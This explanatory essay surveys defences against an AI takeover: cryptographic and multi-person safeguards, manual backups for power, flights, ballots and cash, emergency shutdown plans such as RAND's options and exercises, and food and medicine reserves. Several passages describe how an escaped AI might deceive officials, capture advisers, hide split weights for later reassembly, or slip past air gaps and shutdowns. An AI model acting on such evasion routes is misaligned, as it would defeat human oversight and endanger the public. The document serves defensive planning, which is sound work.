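Vermeer and Heitzenrater, researchers at RAND, are more hopeful that people can keep control of critical systems even against a superintelligence. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, they hypothesise that mathematical and physical limits make reliable safeguards feasible. They illustrate this with two people, Alice and Bob, who exchange a message that an AI called AIvan tries to intercept.

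Vermeer and Heitzenrater give AIvan steadily greater abilities, from finding stored encryption keys to inventing new physics. Alice and Bob respond by moving their keys offline, shielding their equipment against radio signals and adopting encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Their last resort is a one-time pad, a truly random key as long as the message, which they use only once. Without the key, every message of that length is equally possible, so greater intelligence would not help AIvan decode it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that each layer makes AIvan use more time, computing or energy and makes it more likely that somebody will notice the attack, but they do not claim that the defence is perfect.

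AIvan could still try to persuade Alice to hand over the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater consider this uncertain and likely to expose the AI. They suggest making it harder by requiring authorisation from several people or dividing a secret among them.

In a simple version of secret sharing, the secret is the height at which a randomly chosen straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Each person receives a different point on the line. Any two people can draw the line and read off the secret, but one person alone learns nothing about it, because lines through a single point cross the axis at every possible height. Schemes that require three or more people use curves instead of straight lines.

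According to one published critique, such methods may not reliably make AIvan's chance of success extremely small. Human attackers have already defeated many existing safeguards, and layers of trusted people might not be able to guard every weapon, water supply and power station. This is a strong objection to relying on the method for a whole society, but a weaker one for nuclear weapons, which are few enough for governments to guard closely.

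Encryption also solves only part of the problem of command. It can assure Bob that a message came from Alice and that nobody changed it, but it can't stop AIvan from deceiving Alice into sending the order AIvan wants.

### Why this mainly hinders disempowerment

An AI that means to rule needs people to obey it, and if command is spread among many people, capturing any single office won't secure that obedience. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and announced that they were in charge. But the Russian republic had its own elected president, Boris Yeltsin, who called on people to resist. Soldiers did not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. The plotters had taken over the central government but still needed the cooperation of people they didn't control.

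An AI might avoid such a confrontation by becoming the trusted adviser of every governor, general and minister. Their offices would then be legally separate but guided by the same AI. Offices that are meant to check each other therefore need different advisers, including people who can form a judgement without AI.

Divided authority also makes legitimate government slower and can lead to conflict between regions. It is a poor defence if every decision needs so many signatures that frustrated leaders let an AI decide instead. Requiring several people's consent makes most sense for rare and irreversible acts, such as launching a nuclear weapon or suspending an election.

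Spreading command does less to protect against extermination, because an AI would not need an official's permission to release a pathogen. RAND's team also found no plausible route to extinction through nuclear war alone, though a launch might be one stage of a combined attack. Regional authority has some value in a pandemic. Western Australia, one of the successful refuges during COVID-19, could close its border without waiting for the national government to decide.

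### More consents or more places to start

Spreading command can make mass killing easier if it gives more people the power to start it. Requiring four people to agree to a launch is very different from letting each of them launch alone, although both spread command.

In the table below, an AI again has an independent 30 percent chance of winning over each person. The last column assumes that each person has a 90 percent chance of being alive, reachable and willing to carry out a legitimate order.

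| Who can launch | Chance the AI gets a launch | Chance a legitimate order works |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 30% | 90% |
| Four people, if all agree | 0.8% | 66% |
| Six people, if any four agree | 7% | 98% |
| Any one of four people | 76% | 99.99% |
| Any of ten pairs, if both members agree | 61% | Over 99.99% |

The ten pairs might be the senior officers of ten submarines with advance authority to fire. Even with a two-person rule on each submarine, the AI would probably get at least one to launch, and one launch might start a war. Britain's arrangement carries this kind of risk on a small scale. American coded locks reduce it but make retaliation less certain.

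Requiring any four of six people to agree gives the AI a higher chance of succeeding than requiring four particular people to agree, but a legitimate order can still go through if one or two of the six are killed. The AI's chance would be higher still if the six shared an information source.

Starting an attack should therefore require many people to agree, but many people should each be able to stop one. Letting local commanders disconnect weapons or refuse unlawful orders makes a takeover harder without giving more people the power to start a massacre. However, an AI could also use such a veto to disarm a country, so permanently disabling weapons should require more than one person.

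### Human control in current law and policy

American law does not yet forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The defence act for 2025, excerpted in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, states as policy that using AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions, but it contains no explicit ban or penalty.

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved stronger wording in June 2026, in its draft of the 2027 defence act. The draft would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Unlike a separate Senate bill, it would not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. The draft was not yet law in mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National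 Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared it with the version the House had passed.

For other autonomous weapons, a Pentagon directive already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not clearly define them. The Senate draft would require that operators can supervise these weapons, intervene and take manual control, and that the weapons record how they selected targets. The Pentagon's testing office would check how well the weapons work, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The draft also urges the military to "maximize uses" of the technology. Lawfare reports that the defence act for 2026 had already given Congress more oversight of autonomous weapons, including access to the Pentagon's legal analysis.

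In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that the agreement was easy to reach because no political leader would let a machine make that decision or blindly follow its advice. That may be true, but an AI would not need formal authority if it could control what a leader believed about an incoming attack. The agreement also includes no way to check whether either country complies.

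International rules on autonomous weapons are further off. On 21 November 2026, countries ended talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons by deciding to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they did not commit to binding rules. About 100 countries had wanted such rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement.

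The Pentagon plans to put its scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November with a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. Congress must authorise a new command of this type, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass legislation. The Senate draft also calls for a command for robotics and autonomous systems.

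A single headquarters could make it easier to set common safety rules and find faults, but it could also give an AI one especially valuable organisation to capture. Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*, report that each military service will set up its own component of the command. These components would preserve some separation if each could verify orders independently and disconnect its own drones, but would add little protection if they only passed on instructions from headquarters. The number of people involved also matters, because a coup that relies on soldiers can fail when enough of them refuse, while one that relies on drones may need the consent of only a few operators.

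## Manual and offline backups for essential services

An AI that failed to win over the people in command might still take control of the networks that deliver their electricity, money and messages. An analog fallback is a manual, mechanical, paper or offline way to keep such a service running without networked computers. Fallbacks are usually slower and need more people than the systems they replace.

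### Ukraine's power grid in 2015

On 23 December 2015, hackers struck three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies within half an hour and cut off about 225,000 customers. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) reports that the hackers disconnected 30 substations at one of the companies, Kyivoblenergo, for three hours from about 3:35 p.m.

The attackers had probably got in through deceptive emails as early as May 2014, according to CyOTE (2025), a programme linked to Idaho National Laboratory that studies attacks on industrial equipment. During the attack they also flooded telephone lines with calls and scheduled a power cut to the companies' telephone system, so responders struggled to reach each other. They wiped workstations and corrupted the devices that connected the control rooms to the substations, which made it much harder to reverse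 the damage remotely.

Crews drove to the substations and closed the circuit breakers by hand. The outages lasted one to six hours, according to lecture notes from LMU Munich (2026), which attribute the quick recovery to a grid design that still allowed manual control. Repairing the computers took months. More than two months after the attack, NDTV reported that the affected sites were still running "under constrained operations".

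Manual switching restored power within hours, but staff had to work without their normal systems for much longer. The attack was also small. If a company has ten crews and each needs an hour to reach and restore a substation, 30 substations take three hours, but 300 would take 30 hours. If the computers stay unusable, somebody may have to remain at each important substation. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, so 300 posts would need 1,500.

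### Simple controls for the American grid

The Ukrainian attack worried American senators, partly because the US grid is more automated than Ukraine's. In December 2019 Congress passed the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act as part of the annual defence act. It authorised $10 million for a two-year pilot programme in which national laboratories would work with volunteer utilities to protect their most critical equipment. The programme could test analog and other non-digital controls, among other options.

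An electromechanical relay is a control of this kind. Current flowing through a coil pulls on a metal arm, and if the current rises too high, the arm moves and triggers a circuit breaker. Engineers adjust the relay with springs and screws, so a hacker would have to visit it in person to change its settings. A digital relay does the same job in software. Engineers can change its settings from an office, and a hacker who gets into the network may be able to change them too.

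Simple controls can also prevent physical damage, which manual switching can't repair. In a 2007 test at Idaho National Laboratory, researchers wrecked a large diesel generator by using software to disconnect it from the grid and reconnect it out of step. A non-digital relay that blocks reconnection until the generator is back in step would stop this attack. Without such protection, crews might arrive at a substation to find the equipment destroyed, and a large transformer can take more than a year to replace.

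However, engineers must travel to adjust and test these devices, and the devices can't do complicated jobs such as balancing thousands of solar panels and batteries. It makes sense to fit them where a failure would do the most lasting damage and to keep ordinary digital controls elsewhere.

### Ballots, cash, radio and navigation

Paper ballots let people check an election without trusting the computers that counted it. After the 2020 US presidential election, officials in Georgia recounted about 5 million votes by hand. A random sample is usually enough. If the winner of a two-candidate race has 55 percent of the vote, officials typically need to examine about 600 ballots to confirm the result and keep the risk of approving a wrong one below 5 percent. With 51 percent, they need about 15,000. These numbers hardly depend on how many people voted. If the sample does not confirm the result,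 officials count every ballot. If people guard the ballots, these checks prevent an AI from secretly changing the totals, but they do not prevent it from misleading voters beforehand.

Cash lets people trade when banks' computers or card terminals fail. During the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, many shops could accept only cash. The Dutch central bank advises households to keep €70 in cash for each adult and €30 for each child, enough for about three days. In a longer outage, banks would have to pay out money without their normal records, which is much harder to arrange.

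Many people followed the news of the same blackout on battery-powered radios. The US government supports 77 radio stations with backup generators, which together reach more than 90 percent of the population. Radio can tell people where to find water or which official to obey, but an AI with a transmitter could imitate those officials. Listeners therefore need to know in advance which announcements to distrust, as people in Sweden already do.

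Satellite navigation signals are weak and easy to jam. US aviation authorities therefore keep a reduced network of ground beacons, so that an aircraft that loses satellite navigation should be within 100 nautical miles (185 kilometres) of an airport where it can land without satellite signals. Sailors can find their position from the stars to within a mile or two, which is accurate enough to cross an ocean but not to enter a narrow harbour in fog.

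### The grounding of US flights in November 2026

On 13 November 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures across the United States for four and three-quarter hours. ABC News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026) calls it the longest nationwide ground stop since the 11 September 2001 attacks. About 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds had flooded the FAA's network, according to Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). This traffic disrupted radar and radio at 17 of the 22 regional centres that control long-distance flights. The FAA found no sign of a cyberattack.

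The same network carries voice, radar, weather and flight data, so a communications problem can affect several functions at once, as Airways Magazine's *Explained* points out. According to NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), the FAA's chief, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that a technician in Arkansas was installing a router without knowing that the main fibre-optic line was faulty. The technician forced the change through, which set off a cascade of signals on a backup copper line. If Bedford is right, the backup helped spread the failure because it was connected to everything else.

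Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the cause was a misconfigured router. Lars Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that the contractor, L3Harris, instead blamed an incompatibility between two types of router and was waiting for new software to fix it permanently.

About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the halt began, and all of them landed safely. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds were still working. According to *Why a problem on the ground can affect flights* (Bohrer and D'Innocenzio, 2026), if those fail, pilots can still talk directly to nearby aircraft, onboard equipment shows them where those aircraft are, and control towers can signal with bright lights. Many planes also carry satellite phones.

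These methods can help bring aircraft down safely but cannot handle a normal day's traffic. Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, some for other reasons, while medical, police and military flights continued. An attacker able to cause such a failure every day could demand a great deal from the government without killing anyone.

The FAA attributed the instability to its older equipment and said that none of its recently upgraded towers had failed. A backup must be separate from the main system, and people must be able to operate it when that system fails, so a country needs to do more than keep old machines.

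### Limits that bind even a superintelligence

Manual switches also fit a wider argument about what any AI could overcome. Two RAND researchers, Geist and Moon, looked for fundamental limits on what advanced AI could do. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), their work led to the hypothesis that engineers could base safeguards on three limits that even a superintelligence must obey: limits on computation, on information and on the manipulation of physical objects. Vermeer and Heitzenrater illustrated this hypothesis with AIvan.

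Encryption shows how a limit on computation can work. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. An ordinary computer at room temperature must use at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules for every bit it erases. Even if it erased only one bit per key, trying every key would take about 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules, more than a trillion times the energy the Sun will emit in its lifetime. A more intelligent attacker could not reduce that figure, but might find a mathematical shortcut that avoids trying every key. Nobody has proved that the encryption in common use has no such shortcut.

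The limit on information, which protects a one-time pad, is firmer because there is no shortcut to find. Manual operation relies on the limit on physical action. Software can't turn a valve that has no motor, so an AI would need a robot or a person to turn it.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater want engineers to turn such limits into working safeguards the way they design other security systems. They would start with a basic building block, add rules for using it, check that people can follow the rules in practice, and state exactly what the attacker can do. For a hand-operated water valve, the building block is the lack of a motor. The rules might require a call from a colleague the operator knows, and the practical check is whether somebody lives close enough to reach the valve in time. The attacker's abilities must be stated because the valve may be secure against an AI that controls every computer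 but has no robots, yet useless against one with robots at the waterworks.

Gruetzemacher similarly concludes that people do not have to outsmart a superintelligent system if they can rely on constraints it cannot get around. He expects such measures to be easier to pass than a pause in AI development. This is plausible because utilities can install many of them without an international agreement.

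### Which objections apply to manual operation

According to a published critique of Vermeer and Heitzenrater's work, human attackers have already beaten the kinds of safeguard they recommend. The best-known example is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. Engineers had kept the plant's control computers off the internet, a precaution known as an air gap, but the worm could travel on portable drives. The critique adds that attackers can trick people into bypassing encryption or a room shielded against radio signals, and that an AI might need very little data to escape through a slow connection.

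Another objection in the critique is that careful security reviews can take years, which is too long if AI improves quickly. Finally, an AI might invent weapons as unfamiliar to us as the atomic bomb once was, and encryption would not protect against them.

| Objection | Digital barriers, such as air gaps and encryption | Manual operation |
|---|---|---|
| Human attackers have already succeeded | Applies strongly | Applies less, because crews can take over after a barrier fails |
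| People can be deceived | Applies | Applies to forged orders and false readings |
| There may be no time to install safeguards | Applies | Applies to new equipment and training, less to switches already in place |
| New science could bypass them | Applies, for example to encryption | Applies to weapons that kill crews or wreck equipment |

The first objection is much weaker against manual operation. In Ukraine, crews restored the power by hand after hackers had already defeated the digital barriers. But Stuxnet showed the plant's operators normal readings while it damaged the centrifuges. People who work a switch by hand can be misled in the same way if they rely on a digital screen, so they also need a simple gauge with no connection to the network.

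The objection about time applies to both kinds of safeguard. A utility could print circuit diagrams and rehearse with its existing switches within weeks, but replacing thousands of digital relays would take years. The utility should therefore make the quicker preparations first, even if it plans to install better equipment later.

Software cannot move a switch that has no motor, whatever an AI discovers, but an AI could attack the switch's operators or the equipment that the switch controls. Manual operation is therefore most useful against an AI whose power lies mainly in computer networks, and it offers little protection against one with a new weapon or an army of robots.

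### Why fallbacks mainly hinder disempowerment

An AI that controls a country's electricity, payments and communications might threaten to switch them off unless it is given command of the army. If people can run those services without the AI, they are better able to refuse, though it may still be able to cause a lot of disruption.

How long people can refuse depends on how long the fallback lasts and how long repairs take. If engineers need 30 days to rebuild a network from clean equipment and the manual system can run for only three days, the government faces 27 days without the service, during which it might give in. Ukraine's companies supplied electricity for more than two months while their systems were impaired. In the American grounding, repairs took less than five hours, so a small fallback was enough to keep people safe.

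An AI would probably attack several services at once, which could reveal that their backups depend on each other. Repair crews need fuel, petrol pumps need electricity, and shops that accept cash still need deliveries. A power company, a bank and a telephone company might each have a good emergency plan that assumes the other two are working.

Fallbacks also help against gradual disempowerment. Gruetzemacher warns that people could depend on AI for so long that they lose survival skills and control of infrastructure, or can no longer agree to switch it off. Even without a threat, a government that knew of no other way to run its hospitals and power stations would keep the AI in charge after it stopped trusting the system. Working fallbacks make it realistic to replace the AI. They would also limit the harm if a government shut down power or networks to stop an attack.

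Gruetzemacher also argues that resilience could deter an AI from attempting a takeover, because the AI could be less sure of success. Deterrence depends on the AI knowing about the fallbacks and having a better option than attacking. An AI that expected people to shut it down soon might attack anyway.

Unlike bunkers, fallbacks are also useful in ordinary accidents. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects damaging AI incidents to become common as companies put AI into complicated systems that leave little time or spare capacity for correcting errors. He argues that countries able to absorb these incidents could overtake rivals that adopted advanced AI earlier. So even a government that doubts the danger of an AI takeover could have good reason to pay for fallbacks.

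### The smaller effect on deaths

Manual and offline backups save lives when they keep water, electricity and hospitals working. In May 2021, criminals encrypted computers across Ireland's public health service. Staff switched to paper records and kept treating patients, although hospitals cancelled many appointments and the service took about four months to recover fully. If staff had been unable to work on paper, the hospitals would have had to turn away far more people.

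A failure of power and water could kill very many people in cities, but it would be unlikely to kill everyone, because many rural communities draw their own water and grow their own food. Backups would greatly reduce the death toll from an attack on these services, but would not much change the chance of extinction.

Manual and offline backups support the defences that stop a pathogen from spreading, although they do not stop it themselves. If the taps and lights work, people can stay at home longer and factories can keep making filters and vaccines. The backups fail if disease kills or confines the staff who run them, so these staff are among the essential workers who need respirators.

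### Staff, drills, spare parts and lost skills

A fallback that nobody maintains may fail when people need it. For example, switching a power company to manual control might require trained staff, working radios, up-to-date paper diagrams, fuel and the right keys. If each is available 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five will be available at once only 59 percent of the time. If drills raised each figure to 98 percent, all five would be available 90 percent of the time. A realistic drill also reveals dependence on the network, such as electronic door locks or diagrams that exist only on a server.

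Spare parts become harder to find as suppliers move to newer products. Bedford told Congress that FAA workers sometimes 3D-print replacement parts for obsolete machines. Telephone companies are also ending support for some of the older technology in the FAA's network. Simple equipment partly avoids this problem if a local workshop can make its parts, but somebody must keep the drawings.

Skills disappear when people stop using them. If a company stops training people in manual control and 10 percent of the trained staff leave each year, half will be gone in under seven years and 88 percent in 20. Those who stay will also get worse at it. The US Navy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in the mid-2000s and resumed about a decade later, partly out of concern about attacks on satellite navigation. It still had instructors and textbooks, but after a longer gap a company might have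 neither.

AI may speed up this loss, because it can take over judgement as well as routine work. Before four Polish clinics introduced an AI aid, their doctors found precancerous growths in the bowels of 28 percent of patients. After the clinics began using it, doctors found growths in 22 percent of the patients they examined without it. The clinics did not assign patients at random, so other changes may explain part of the fall. But the result fits the worry that people can lose a skill within months while still doing the job.

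Fallbacks are easiest to maintain when people use them regularly. Election workers handle paper ballots at every election, so they don't need to learn a separate emergency procedure. Cash stays practical only while enough customers pay with it and shops accept it. Norway strengthened its citizens' right to pay with cash in 2024. Power companies could practise manual operation by running one district by hand for a day each month.

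Regular practice in manual operation costs money, and a company that keeps extra staff for it may lose business to one that leaves everything to AI. Regulators could remove that disadvantage by requiring every company to pass the same unannounced test, with its AI systems and outside networks disconnected. The tests would need to begin while experienced operators are still available to train others.

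## Emergency shutdown of AI infrastructure, and the supplies needed to survive it

If an AI escaped control, a government could try to stop it by shutting down the data centres, networks or power stations it runs on. Food and water supplies depend on the same networks and power stations, so people might need manual backups. A government that plans a shutdown must also plan how people will survive it.

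### What an escaped AI depends on

Gruetzemacher uses the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of losing control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. People need a plan for regaining control in the first case, but no plan would work in the second, so engineers have to prevent it beforehand. He wants them to identify situations that people could not reverse and change the systems involved so that reversal becomes possible. For example, power stations could have a physical off switch that software cannot override, and restarting them could require two people on site.

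An AI may deliberately resist human control, or people may lose control by accident, as when many AI systems react to each other too fast for anyone to intervene. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers like the rules that halt stock trading after a sharp fall. If an AI resists, he wants governments to escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they have checked that the AI is no longer a threat.

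Both responses target five things an AI needs to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. These are listed roughly in order of how much shutting them down would hurt people, with electricity the worst. Gruetzemacher sorts the measures into three classes.

| Class | Scale | Against an AI that resists | After an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One data centre at most | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using other AI against it | Automatic kill switches, human approval at checkpoints |
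| 1 | Parts of the critical infrastructure | Closing groups of data centres, cutting networks, disabling robots | Emergency orders from regulators, splitting up national networks |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Closing power stations and factories | Shutdowns across several countries at once |

Class 2 measures would probably disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people. He would reserve them for an imminent loss of human power.

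Even a successful shutdown may leave the AI intact. It might have split its weights into pieces and hidden them on phones and home computers, along with a small program that monitors the news and would reassemble the AI when governments were reported to be lifting their restrictions. Gruetzemacher therefore argues that people should remove the AI before they restore what they shut down. If they can't, they might turn the power back on but leave the networks off, or replace the hardware. Food and medicine would have to last through this clean-up, which could take much longer than stopping the AI.

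He acknowledges that the boundaries between the classes are vague, and that the framework doesn't cover how to detect a loss of control or how countries would coordinate. Coordination is a serious omission, because an AI running in twenty countries would keep running if only one of them shut it down.

### RAND's three global options

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) asked what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI that had already spread around the world. He considered an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear weapons, an internet shutdown and specialised AI tools.

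A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse that creates sudden high voltages in wires. At its strongest, the pulse's electric field reaches 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long. But the field from each explosion exceeds 75 percent of that strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States this strongly would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and a tenth of the world's land about 150. A higher explosion would reach a larger area with a weaker pulse.

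Nobody knows how much damage even the strongest pulse would do. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, and data centres may be well shielded. Long cables pick up more of the pulse, so the attack might wreck the power grid while many of the AI's computers survived. People would then have lost the equipment they needed to keep fighting. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer doubts the pulse is a viable option.

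The internet has no single off switch, but Vermeer describes three ways to disrupt it:

- **Routing.** Networks announce to each other which addresses they can reach. If all the largest operators withdrew their announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. However, most of these operators are probably outside the United States.
- **Names.** Twelve organisations, nine of them American, run the 13 root servers behind the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. If they all stopped, most lookups would fail after about a day, when stored copies expired. But an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
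- **Physical connections.** Networks meet at more than 1,000 exchange points, and companies have laid or planned over 600 undersea cables. Disabling the largest 10 to 20 exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private links would keep working.

Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper for RAND, argues that a complete shutdown isn't necessary to disrupt an AI. He is right if the AI still needs to copy itself, because model weights are slow to send over slow links. But short instructions to copies or robots already in place could get through over almost any link that still works.

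Vermeer's last option is to fight AI with AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up computing power the AI would otherwise use, while a "hunter/killer" AI would find the AI's copies and delete them. The hunter could run on whole data centres, while its target might have to take whatever computers it could find. But a hunter capable enough to win might need so much freedom that people could lose control of it too. Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other options, but nobody has built any for this purpose. Gruetzemacher would use them mainly to remove the AI after a shutdown had contained it.

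Vermeer concludes that existing tools probably could not defeat an AI that had spread worldwide, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning together before a crisis. His findings are a strong argument against improvising a global shutdown. They provide little evidence about a local shutdown prepared in advance, because he deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres.

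### The "Robot Insurgency" exercise

RAND has also simulated such a crisis with people who might have to manage one. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise that it ran four times from spring 2025, with different participants each time. Of the 50 people who took part, 17 were current or former US government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played the president's senior national security advisers.

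The participants first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Nobody knew who was responsible, and the participants had to advise the president on how to respond and prevent more attacks. The story then moved forward a week. Uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, spread around the world and begun taking over factories, and nobody knew what they wanted. The participants had to advise the president again.

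Players in all four runs wanted to shut down infected machines, but they found that the government was poorly prepared to do so. Among the things they lacked were:

- a way to shut down particular machines instead of all of them, and arrangements with the companies that make and run them;
- a list of the infrastructure to unplug first;
- communications that the AI could not have compromised;
- backup systems for finance, food and health care;
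- estimates of the harm that their own emergency measures would do;
- a detailed plan.

The decision was harder because the players did not know who was behind the attack. An attack by China would have required military preparations, while an escaped AI would have required quick cooperation with China, and the players thought they could not do both. They identified some steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating suspect data centres and protecting critical infrastructure. Some players wanted citizens to destroy dangerous machines, but others feared this would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

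Several of the players in the exercise had held senior government posts, so if they did not know what to unplug, a government facing a real attack might not know either. The exercise can't show how likely such an attack is or whether any response would work, because RAND wrote the scenario and nobody tested the responses.

### Why leaders must know that people can survive

Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will order a drastic shutdown only if they are confident the population can survive it. Preparing food, medicine and power would therefore make leaders more willing to order a shutdown, as well as saving lives during one.

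With better preparations, a shutdown would kill fewer people, so it could save lives on average even when a takeover is less likely. Suppose leaders expect a takeover to kill half of humanity, as Greenblatt does, and count only deaths. If a shutdown would certainly stop the takeover but kill 10 percent of people, it saves lives on average only when the chance of a takeover is above 20 percent. If preparations cut the shutdown's death toll to 1 percent of people, the chance need only be above 2 percent.

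| Share of people the shutdown would kill | Chance of takeover that justifies it, if it always works | If it works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 1% | 2% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

These thresholds would be lower if leaders also counted the loss of human freedom or of future generations. But 1 percent of the world's population is about 80 million people. If leaders acted whenever the chance of a takeover reached 2 percent, 49 out of 50 shutdowns would be unnecessary. Reserves make a worldwide shutdown easier to justify, but it would still be a terrible choice.

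### Food when electricity and industry fail

Modern farms need fuel, fertiliser, pesticides and electric pumps. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates how far harvests would fall if the world lost its electricity and industry. It uses a statistical model fitted to data on four crops that provide 57 percent of the calories people eat. In its scenario, farmers have enough diesel to run their machines in the first year, and about a tenth of the usual fertiliser and pesticides. After that, they have only draft animals and manure.

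| Crop | Fall in yield in the first year | Fall once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Losses reach 75 percent in some heavily industrialised farming regions, such as parts of central Europe, and are lowest in Africa. A separate study, *Agricultural input shocks affect crop yields more in the high-yielding areas* (2023), also found that losing such supplies reduces yields most in the most productive regions.

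Losses could easily be worse. The model leaves out seed supplies, and many farmers buy new hybrid seed every year. It also assumes that enough transport survives to deliver supplies and food, and that farmers can find tools and trained animals. An earlier estimate, based on yields before industrial farming, was a 60 percent fall.

A planned shutdown of a few weeks would do much less harm to farming, especially outside planting and harvest. People would have to live mainly on stored food. Moersdorf and colleagues estimate that world reserves would last four to seven months. Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, calculates that US reserves would last 21 to 22 months from September, just before the main harvest, and almost 70 months from December. Richards assumes that Americans would waste little, eat an average of 2,100 calories a day, and stop using crops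 for animal feed and fuel.

In a short shutdown, distribution is likely to be a bigger problem than the total amount of food. About nine-tenths of the September reserve is stored crops, mainly maize and soybeans, which are of little use to a city if nobody can transport and process them. Small stockpiles close to where people live would help. A month's food for one person at 2,100 calories a day is about 17.5 kilograms of rice, which costs around $9 at a wholesale price of 50 cents a kilogram. A month's supply for everyone in the United States would cost roughly $3 billion, plus packaging and storage. Households would still need clean water and a way to cook.

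In a longer emergency, people could eat the crops now used for animal feed and fuel. *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025) reports that this would make about 70 percent more calories available worldwide, enough for some 4 billion more people. The maize that the United States turned into fuel in 2022 contained enough calories for 600 million. If all harvests fell by 48 percent and people ate the whole crop, they would have 0.52 × 1.7, or about 88 percent, of the calories they get from crops today. Careful rationing might cover that gap, but only if food could still reach the places that needed it. Governments could prepare by allowing fuel companies to suspend their use of crops in an emergency.

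### Food without normal farming

An attacker could also destroy crops directly, for example with plant diseases. Richards considers the extreme case in which every crop in the world dies at once but industry keeps working. Growing enough food for the United States under artificial light would take almost seven times the country's annual electricity production. Feeding natural gas to edible bacteria is more practical, and companies already do this to make animal feed.

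Feeding all Americans this way would require plants costing about $530 billion, or roughly $1,600 per person. They would use 16 percent of the country's annual gas production and 6 percent of its electricity. Richards thinks the country could probably build them before its food ran out, although a disaster in September would leave little room for delay. Existing mills, breweries and fuel plants could also turn wood into sugar, providing perhaps three months' worth of food over a year. The bacteria do not provide complete nutrition, so people would also need other foods or supplements. *Food Without Agriculture* (García Martínez, Behr and Denkenberger, 2024) concludes that fermentation and chemical synthesis can supply all the essential amino acids, vitamins and main nutrients.

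The rest of the world has less time. According to *Methane Single Cell Protein* (2022), factories could meet the world's protein needs in 2.5 to 4.5 years, at a retail price of $3 to $5 per dry kilogram. If the product were 70 percent protein, a daily ration of 60 grams of protein would cost about 25 to 45 cents. This is affordable, but world food reserves would run out long before the factories were ready. Governments could shorten the delay by designing and testing the factories in advance.

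These factories are useful only if gas, electricity and construction continue, so they would help after an attack on crops but not during a general power shutdown. People would then depend on stored food and simpler methods, such as growing seaweed and extracting protein from leaves. Neither of these methods could replace a normal harvest at short notice.

### Water, medicine and backup power

People can survive for weeks without food but only a few days without water, and most city water systems need electric pumps. Aid agencies aim to provide at least 15 litres per person per day for drinking, cooking and washing. For a city of 1 million, that is 15,000 tonnes a day, or 500 loads in 30-tonne tankers. Tankers could supply hospitals and some neighbourhoods, but giving waterworks their own generators and fuel would be more practical, with households storing water for the first few days.

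Medicine is harder to stockpile because there are so many kinds and they expire. About 2 million Americans have type 1 diabetes and cannot live without insulin, which lasts roughly a month at room temperature. More than 500,000 depend on dialysis, usually at clinics that need electricity and over 100 litres of purified water for each treatment. Pharmacies could hold several extra months of essential drugs and sell the oldest first to limit waste. Dialysis patients would need designated clinics with guaranteed power and water.

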